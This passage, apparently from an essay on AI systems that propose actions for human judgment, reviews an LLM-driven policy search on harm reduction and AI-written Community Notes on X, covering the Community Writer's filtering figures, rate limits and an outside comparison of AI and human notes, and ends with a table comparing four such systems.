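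The weights had much less effect on harm. With equal weights, the algorithm usually chose a single policy, and this reduced severity 73% as much as 11 policies did. It's hard to believe that one rule, such as openness about data collection, would provide most of the protection against political manipulation. Perhaps the model writes a milder story whenever it's given a new law. Researchers could test this by having it rewrite the stories with a law unrelated to the harm, and by asking people to rate the stories for the winning sets of policies.

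In one of the original stories, a false article claims that drinking pesticide helps people lose weight, and a labourer considers trying it. In the version rewritten with eight policies in force, the headline still appears, now with a notice that AI helped write the article, and the labourer still finds such headlines alluring. That may be a sensible guess about labels, but the prediction is based only on the model's own writing.

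Barnett and colleagues say that they measure perceived harm reduction, not actual harm reduction, and that they intend the results as a starting point for policymakers. They acknowledge that the lay raters were not a representative group of citizens. The system is good evidence that software can search for options using public ratings, but no evidence that the chosen policies would work.

### AI-written Community Notes

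AI systems on X already propose actions for people to judge every day. Community Notes shows a correction or some context under a post if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that language models write notes alongside people, while only people rate them. X accepted the first AI note writer in September 2025.

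Each note an AI writer could propose is a candidate action. Raters decide whether a note is published, so the models' task is to decide which notes are worth the raters' time.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the largest AI writer, called the Community Writer. They run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they are reporting on their own product, though the notes data and the writer's code are public. Their figures cover four weeks in June 2026. The writer's largest source was a feed of posts that users had questioned in some way, for example by asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post was true:

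| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Kept by a model that predicts which posts will get an accepted note | 116,649 |
| Given a draft note | 76,787 |
| Sent to human raters after automatic checks | 8,981 |
| Given a note that raters accepted | 946 |

The models removed 98.7% of posts before any rater saw a note. Raters accepted a note on 10.5% of the remaining posts. Across all four of its feeds, the Community Writer submitted notes on about 37,600 posts, and raters accepted notes on about 3,500 (9.3%).

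#### Saving the raters' time

A note needs about ten ratings before it can appear publicly. The Community Writer checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note after as few as three if a model predicts it will fail. Partly for this reason, the Community Writer produced 52% of all accepted notes in June while using 22% of all ratings. It got nearly four times as many accepted notes per rating as all other writers combined, human and AI.

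The platform also limits how many notes each AI writer may submit a day, based on how its earlier notes were rated. The writer's rate is its accepted notes minus its rejected ones, divided by its total. Notes with few ratings and no verdict don't count. A writer with 15 accepted and 5 rejected notes out of 100 has a rate of 10% and may submit 50 notes a day, while a rate of 20% allows 500. The bus city could copy this rule if several agents competed for the same panel.

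The filters that produce these savings can also throw away good notes. For the first filter, this loss can be estimated from the notes people wrote. The largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts that received an accepted human note, and 55.8% remained after the first model had filtered it. The filter therefore dropped about a quarter of the posts in the feed where people had shown that a good note was possible. The later stages have no such check. In the same feed, the writer drafted notes for about 67,800 posts without submitting any, and nobody knows how many of those drafts raters would have accepted. Sending raters a small random sample of them would give an estimate.

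The number of notes accepted per day, from all writers, rose by 86% between the start of September 2025 and 20 September 2026. Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as an addition to human work. As evidence, they report that 42% of posts with an accepted note had only AI notes, while 30% had only human ones. But a person who sees a good AI note has little reason to write another, so some of the 42% might have received a human note if there had been no AI note.

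#### An outside test

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters accepted 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. They rejected 1.12% of the AI notes and 4.13% of the human ones, and left the rest undecided.

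The comparison is unfair to the AI notes because the platform's algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings, and AI notes received a median of 22 ratings while human notes received 51. X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the human note usually came first. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored 0.21 and human notes 0.18, and the acceptance rates no longer differed significantly.

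Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes received better ratings across the political spectrum, but they estimate that the advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters and only 0.01 among right-leaning raters, on a scale where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. A system that depends on agreement between left and right should report the figures for each side separately, because an average would hide the difference.

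The most instructive problem was that the AI wrote unnecessary notes. On posts with both AI and human notes, 36.6% of the less favourable ratings of AI notes marked them as unnecessary, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI often took jokes, satire or personal opinions literally and corrected them. Raters were about equally likely to call AI and human notes incorrect, so factual errors were not the main difference. An agent can make the same mistake if it finds the best new timetable for a bus route whose passengers were happy with the old one.

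AI writing is also concentrated among a few accounts. By June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes, and only 19 of the 65 AI accounts that had begun the admission process were still active. If one AI writer systematically overlooks a topic, human writers may be the only ones left to notice the omission.

#### What the raters' verdicts leave out

Raters judge the note itself, and no step predicts what readers will believe or do after seeing it, so the system is more like training on human feedback than like Konya's formula. In earlier research cited by Miller and colleagues, reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, but that figure is for notes in general. For AI notes, the two studies measured ratings, acceptance and, in SpaceXAI's case, views.

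The models also learn from a constant supply of votes on very similar actions. The Community Writer compares each new draft with up to 200 of its own recent successes and failures. A city that changes its timetable every few months would have no such record. The good results on X therefore support using models to choose what people should review, but they support letting an agent act on a score without a vote much less strongly.

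### The systems compared

| | 2023 trial runs | Democratic AI | Policy search | AI-written Community Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences? | Nobody's, only example items | Players of an online game | Lay people recruited online, with costs set by the authors | Volunteer raters on X |
| How many options? | One printed answer per question | Many versions of one sharing rule | A small part of up to 2.1 billion sets | Drafts for 76,787 posts in the largest feed in four weeks |
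| How did it predict impacts? | A language model described them | Simulated players acted them out | A language model rewrote stories | It predicted raters' verdicts instead |
| What did people check? | No human check reported | They played under the rules and voted | They rated 18 stories to test the model | They rated every submitted note that got enough attention |
| Real outcomes? | None | Yes, within the game | None, only perceived harm | Acceptance and views, but not effects on readers |
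| Untested link | Whether the scores are right | Prediction outside a simple game | Whether the policies would have the predicted effects | Whether an accepted note has the effect people want |

The trial runs and the policy search used a language model to predict impacts but never compared those predictions with real events. In Democratic AI and Community Notes, people judged real results or real notes, but neither system scored a predicted impact against items that people had voted on. None of the four systems therefore provides a real-world test of the method's central step, using votes on outcomes to choose between actions that nobody has seen.
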